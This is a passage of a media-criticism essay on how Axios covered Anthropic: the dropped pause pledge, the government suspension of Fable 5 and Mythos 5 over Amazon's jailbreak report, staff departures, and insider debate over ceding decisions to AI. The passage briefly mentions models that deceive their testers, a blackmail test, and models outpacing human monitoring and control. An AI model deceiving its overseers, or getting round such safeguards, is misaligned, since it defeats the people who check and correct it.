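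Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought relying on the footnote would have tempted it to play down the risk its own models added. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. This is a good defence of the new policy, but it does little to defend the old one, because many people had taken the commitment to pause as binding and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Anthropic also gave up the commitment before it was tested, conceding in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, pausing while unsafe rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

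TIME broke the news in an exclusive published the day the new policy took effect, according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said the change showed that Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Semafor overstated the old rule, writing that Anthropic would have stopped training unless it could be "certain" of safety, when the policy required only that the risk be acceptable.

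Axios seems to have published no full story on the rewrite of the policy, although one of its newsletters that month discussed Anthropic's safety image. It had mentioned the policy's levels in May 2025 without naming the policy, and neither of its two main stories about the shutdown of Claude models in June 2026 mentioned the policy. This is a serious gap, because Axios often describes Anthropic as the cautious company.

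### The jailbreak report on Fable 5

Anthropic also removed cyber operations from the RSP in February 2026. Version 2.2 had listed them as a capability to keep assessing, and Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic gave no reason for the removal. Less than four months later, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because of worries about cyberattacks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as the general-use version of its more restricted model Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported on June 13 that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told officials it could get around those safeguards, or "jailbreak" the model. Sources told Axios that the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat.

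Anthropic described the problem as much less serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the technique had identified a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic accepted that Fable's safeguards weren't perfect and expected someone to eventually bypass them broadly, but it said no tester had yet done so.

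Axios handled this finding better than the blackmail test. It included Anthropic's objection and quoted a named expert who had read Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not chosen independently of the company. Still, she gave a technical judgement under her own name that other experts could dispute, which the officials who saw a national security threat did not do.

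### "They screwed us"

The documents establish that the government restricted access to two Anthropic models, but they contain very little about its reasons. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The order didn't bar American customers, but Anthropic switched off both models for everybody, saying this was necessary to comply.

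Three days after the order, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said in its headline that "personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline". The title quotes an unnamed administration official, who said that colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance were now questioning that. Officials accused the company of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity and of releasing Fable although it knew a jailbreak was possible. They had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Another source said that when Amazon's report arrived, Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue".

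Anthropic's side disputed most of this. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had worked with the government on who could use Mythos, that it had cut off the foreign entity, a telecom company, without needing a threat, and that it hadn't refused to resolve the jailbreak problem. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had told Axios only that the government "did not object". Axios didn't point out this difference, which matters to the charge that Anthropic behaved recklessly.

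The accounts of June 12 also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Both may have happened, but Anthropic looks stubborn in the official's account, while the source's makes the government look arbitrary.

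The evidence in the story doesn't support such a definite headline. A bad relationship could explain why the two sides failed to settle the matter in a day, but the sources also described a disputed security flaw and an earlier quarrel over China. Axios extended the theory to Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, even though a White House official told it that the two disputes were completely unrelated. Readers also can't tell how many people supported the theory, since Axios quoted "an administration official", "a White House official" and a "source familiar with the administration's thinking". In *They screwed us*, the software developer Willison (2026) reasonably called the story the best collection of "behind-the-scenes gossip" he had seen on the affair.

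*Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable* (2026) compared other explanations from other outlets' sources, including a Semafor report that the cause may have been a China-linked group's access to Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported a detail missing from Axios's account of the call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to people familiar with Amazon, Jassy had stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs. If so, Amazon's warning doesn't explain why the government restricted only Anthropic. An official had told Axios that no other model reached the bar set by Mythos.

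The government quickly reversed itself. It let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. His testimony is evidence that the decision was hurried, but not that it was personal.

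One of Axios's sources had predicted that the dispute might end with an "attitude fix", in which officials no longer felt dismissed. The June 26 letter, quoted in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), credits Anthropic's engagement with "significant progress" and mentions its promise to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick also determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, but the letter doesn't identify them. Officials may have been satisfied by better security, a change in Anthropic's attitude, or its promise to consult them before its next release.

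## Staff who joined, staff who left and insiders who are not named

Anyone can confirm that a researcher has changed jobs, usually from the researcher's own post on X, but the reason for the move is much harder to establish. Axios has also published two large stories about what people inside Anthropic believe, and both rely almost entirely on sources readers can't identify.

### Three arrivals from OpenAI

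Jan Leike's move is the most clearly connected with safety. He co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI more capable than themselves, until he resigned in May 2024. Axios's *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted his complaints at length. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders replied that they were willing to delay releases if a model wasn't yet safe enough.

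About two weeks after resigning, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic. Axios covered this in the second item of a newsletter, *Altman adopts the Zuckerberg playbook* (2024), and explained it mainly through the conflict at OpenAI. Axios wrote little about Anthropic beyond naming its backers, noting that former OpenAI staff had founded it, and making the unsupported remark that Claude was "focused on more responsible answers to prompts". Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) added the useful detail that Leike would work on much the same topics as before.

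Leike's change of employer is informative because his work stayed the same. He knew OpenAI from the inside, had publicly described what was wrong there, and thought he could do the research better at Anthropic. At the time he could judge Anthropic only from outside, but he was still leading its safety work a year later, when Axios asked him about the blackmail test. His move was also part of the competition for talent. Fortune (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers, so a reputation for safety can be a recruiting tool even when it is deserved.

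Axios responded to the resignations at OpenAI with a newsletter headlined *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024). Four days later, it wrote that the exits were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over the company's speed as a sign of a wider divide. That view looks less convincing now, because by November 2026 Axios was itself reporting that some insiders wanted AI companies to stop training new models.

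John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." Later that month, Fortune (2024) still counted him in an exodus of OpenAI's safety researchers. He may have been polite about his old employer, but a reporter would need evidence to say so.

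Schulman left Anthropic after about five months for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. In *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, Goldman (2025) wrote for Fortune that Schulman's reason for leaving was unclear. Axios seems to have published no separate story on his arrival or departure. Anyone who counts his arrival in favour of Anthropic's safety work should be willing to count his quick exit against it, but without knowing his reasons, it's better to count neither.

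Axios gave much more attention to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software. Its May 2026 article *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* called the hire "a major coup" in the competition for elite researchers. Karpathy joined the pre-training team, which carries out the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge and abilities. He would also help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research.

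Axios reasonably left safety out of the story. Karpathy said he was joining because the next few years of work on language models would be "especially formative" and he wanted to get back to research. His hire shows that Anthropic can attract famous engineers, but it isn't evidence that the company is careful. If anything, using Claude to speed up the training of the next Claude is a step towards the self-improving AI that Clark and Amodei warn about.

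### The "whistleblower" who reported no wrongdoing

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined from OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why on X. He wrote that AI developers think the technology could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that this was not a marketing stunt. The post had more than 115 million views when Mills interviewed him on September 9.

The new information in the interview was about money. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before their stock vests, and Coxon left after four. If he had stayed two more months, he would have owned his first shares shortly before they began trading in November. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Mills pointed out that other researchers had resigned over safety only after years of work, presumably with their stock vested.

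Giving up that stock is a much better sign of sincerity than anything Amodei offered when he warned about jobs. Mills disclosed that Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, but it seems far-fetched that he is trying to profit by hurting a rival. His warning covers every company building advanced AI, and a public that believed it would be unlikely to spare OpenAI. Coxon could still be sincere and wrong about the danger.

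The headline calls Coxon a "whistleblower", which normally means someone who exposes wrongdoing in their own organisation. But Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and could help people justify pressing ahead. He was criticising how people in the industry reason, but he disclosed no broken rule or concealed result.

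In the article itself, Mills calls Coxon a researcher, not a whistleblower. Coxon would count as a whistleblower in the loose sense of someone who warns the public from inside an industry. But most readers will take the word in its stricter sense, and someone who saw only the headline would expect an accusation that Coxon explicitly declined to make.

His statement doesn't clear Anthropic either. He said only that he hadn't seen it happen, and one researcher sees just part of a large company in four months. It still deserves more weight than the same statement from a spokesperson, because Coxon had just left over safety and had no obvious reason to protect the company.

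### More than two dozen sources

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about powerful unreleased models. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies could release such models safely. They generally worried that the models were becoming more capable faster than researchers were learning to monitor and control them.

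The sources said the companies could stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally, or keep the models but sell outsiders some access through products for business, science and mathematics. They could also stop training new models. Some insiders favoured this last option because they doubted that anyone would solve the control problem, while others thought it could be solved. The headline, "models too powerful to ever release", reflects only the more pessimistic side of this debate.

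Anthropic objected to the first option. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. This is a good point, because a model that can deceive its testers would still be running inside the company, possibly helping to build its successor.

The rest of the reply was vaguer. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", which commits it to nothing, much like the wording on pauses in its current safety policy. As an example, it said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security, but the story doesn't identify the model or the length of the delay. The spokesperson didn't deny that the debate was happening. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

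With two dozen sources, it is very unlikely that a few unhappy people misled Mills about whether the debate exists. But readers can't infer from that number what share of the staff agree. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and 25 had spoken to her, she would have heard from one in 400, and the views of the rest would be unknown.

The 25 wouldn't be a random sample, either. Someone frightened by an unreleased model has more reason to talk to a reporter than someone who thinks the work is going well, and one worried source can introduce the reporter to others. Mills also wrote that her sources came from "inside and outside those companies" without giving the split. She described them as familiar with the debates, which doesn't mean they all shared the alarm, so they could include a researcher who thought his colleagues were overreacting.

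The claim that "many employees" hold this view therefore rests on what the sources believed about their colleagues. Mills could have strengthened it by reporting how many sources worked at each company and how many personally opposed a release, since neither number would identify anyone. The same problem affects her report that employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. She attributed the related complaint, that executives were out of touch with the risks, to "multiple frontier AI company employees", and readers can't tell whether any of them worked at Anthropic.

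Some support for the story is public and comes from an identifiable person. Mills cited a September post in which Anthropic's alignment lead said that AI development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. The lead is only one person, but he is senior and his job gives him a close view of the problem.

### "Surrendering human free will"

In the next day's scoop, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) made a more damaging claim about Anthropic and this time did not say how many sources supported it. The claim also differs between the headline and the body of the story.

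The headline is about "surrendering human free will", but the first sentence describes a "common view inside Anthropic" that people should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Giving up some decisions is very different from giving up free will. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, hands over some decisions but still decides where to go. Mills attributes the phrase about free will to critics, who call any such handover a slippery slope, so the headline presents what they fear might follow as if it were the proposal.

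Further down, the common view becomes "a consensus" that has developed "among some employees". This could describe a dozen people or half the company, since any group that agrees has a consensus. These employees reportedly believe that humans will safely cede authority to such AI and, in many cases, should. The forecast ("will") doesn't imply the recommendation ("should"), because a person can expect a handover and dread it.

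Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made that distinction to Mills. He said the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, then added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." He was the only person at an AI company who commented under his own name for the story. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and he was describing AI safety circles in general rather than Anthropic.

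The most striking exhibit is a slide from several years ago, disclosed in litigation, which described the better world Anthropic wanted as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Axios called it a product vision slide but didn't say who wrote it or whether the company's leaders had approved it. The slide shows that somebody at Anthropic once used those words, perhaps as a joke, but it's poor evidence of what employees believe now.

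Mills then listed four of Amodei's past remarks as examples of areas where he thinks "the best choice will be for humans to step back". Only one clearly fits, Amodei's statement in a February 2026 *New York Times* interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives and safety are at stake. The same month he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy, but only if adversaries deployed them first. Anthropic has refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for such weapons.

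The third remark comes from a 2024 interview in which Amodei said that AI systems "will be the PIs" and would be "ordering humans" or other AI systems around. A PI, or principal investigator, heads a research group, so he was talking about who will run laboratories, although Axios filed the remark under "Education". The news agency AFP reported the same words as a prediction in a story published by The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). That is the better reading, because Amodei does not say in the quotation that he would welcome it.

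The fourth is from Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", where he imagined AI systems distributing resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He was asking how people would live if AI did most of the work. He offered this as one of several possibilities, alongside a large universal basic income, and warned that all of them could have many problems. Mills called it "one possible future economy" and mentioned his condition that the judgements could derive from human values. Her summary of the passage was fair, but she was wrong to list it among the things he thinks best.

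She also included two statements that went against the headline. Amodei had said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

### Amodei's answer

Amodei replied on X the same day, writing that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accepted that some uses of AI might have to slow down or stop, to give people time to adapt to job losses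 or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision.

The distinction rebuts the headline but leaves many cases unclear. Driving a car is clearly a task and setting the law is clearly government, but many people would say that an AI that decides how to share out an economy's resources is governing, even if engineers call it a task. Amodei needed to explain whether the idea in his 2024 essay counts as a task or as government.

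AFP observed that he "did not address his previous remarks on the topic". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that he had pointed to his earlier essays and interviews in favour of democratic oversight. Both accounts can be right, since he defended himself by citing his writing in general but apparently did not address the particular quotations that Axios had used against him.

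In the post, Amodei had called the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI a constant theme of his essays. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objected in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody had voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that the public wouldn't if asked. This challenge is stronger than the charge about free will because it concerns what Anthropic is already doing. AFP made a related point by setting Amodei's call for possible limits on self-improving AI beside Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company said that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".

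Amodei also attacked his competitors, writing that some AI chief executives were engaged in "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and repeated slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products. Meta's Alexandr Wang had recently written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman had made similar statements. Mills acknowledged that neither had named Anthropic.

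Her own reporting partly supports the charge. She wrote that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it was feeding a public backlash, a political worry rather than a disagreement about the future. Constantin reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, sided with Amodei against the slogans. But Amodei did not name any product that a rival should have built differently. Castro noted that he described all the companies as automating more and more complex work while adding safeguards, so the complaint about slogans could apply to Anthropic too. Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used about AI governance.

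Axios published a follow-up within nine hours, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), which set out Amodei's distinction clearly and quoted his attack on rivals. But it left out the word "absurd" and described the morning's scoop as reporting about "a growing ideological divide among top AI executives". That description was partly right, but the scoop had opened with a view inside Anthropic. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by the story and that it had covered Anthropic's response "at length", though the response took up one sentence of the story.

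### Which claims hold up

Amodei wants AI to take over some life-or-death decisions, and has said so under his own name. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that he wants people to surrender their free will. He denies it, it appears in none of the four remarks, and Axios's first sentence is about something much smaller.

The claim about employees is harder to settle. Amodei can speak for himself, but his denial is little evidence of what his staff believe, and the spokesperson didn't deny that some of them favour a handover. It's quite plausible that some do, given what Ball said about the wider field. But the only evidence readers have that the view is "common" inside Anthropic is the word of an unstated number of people whose jobs, employers and motives they don't know.
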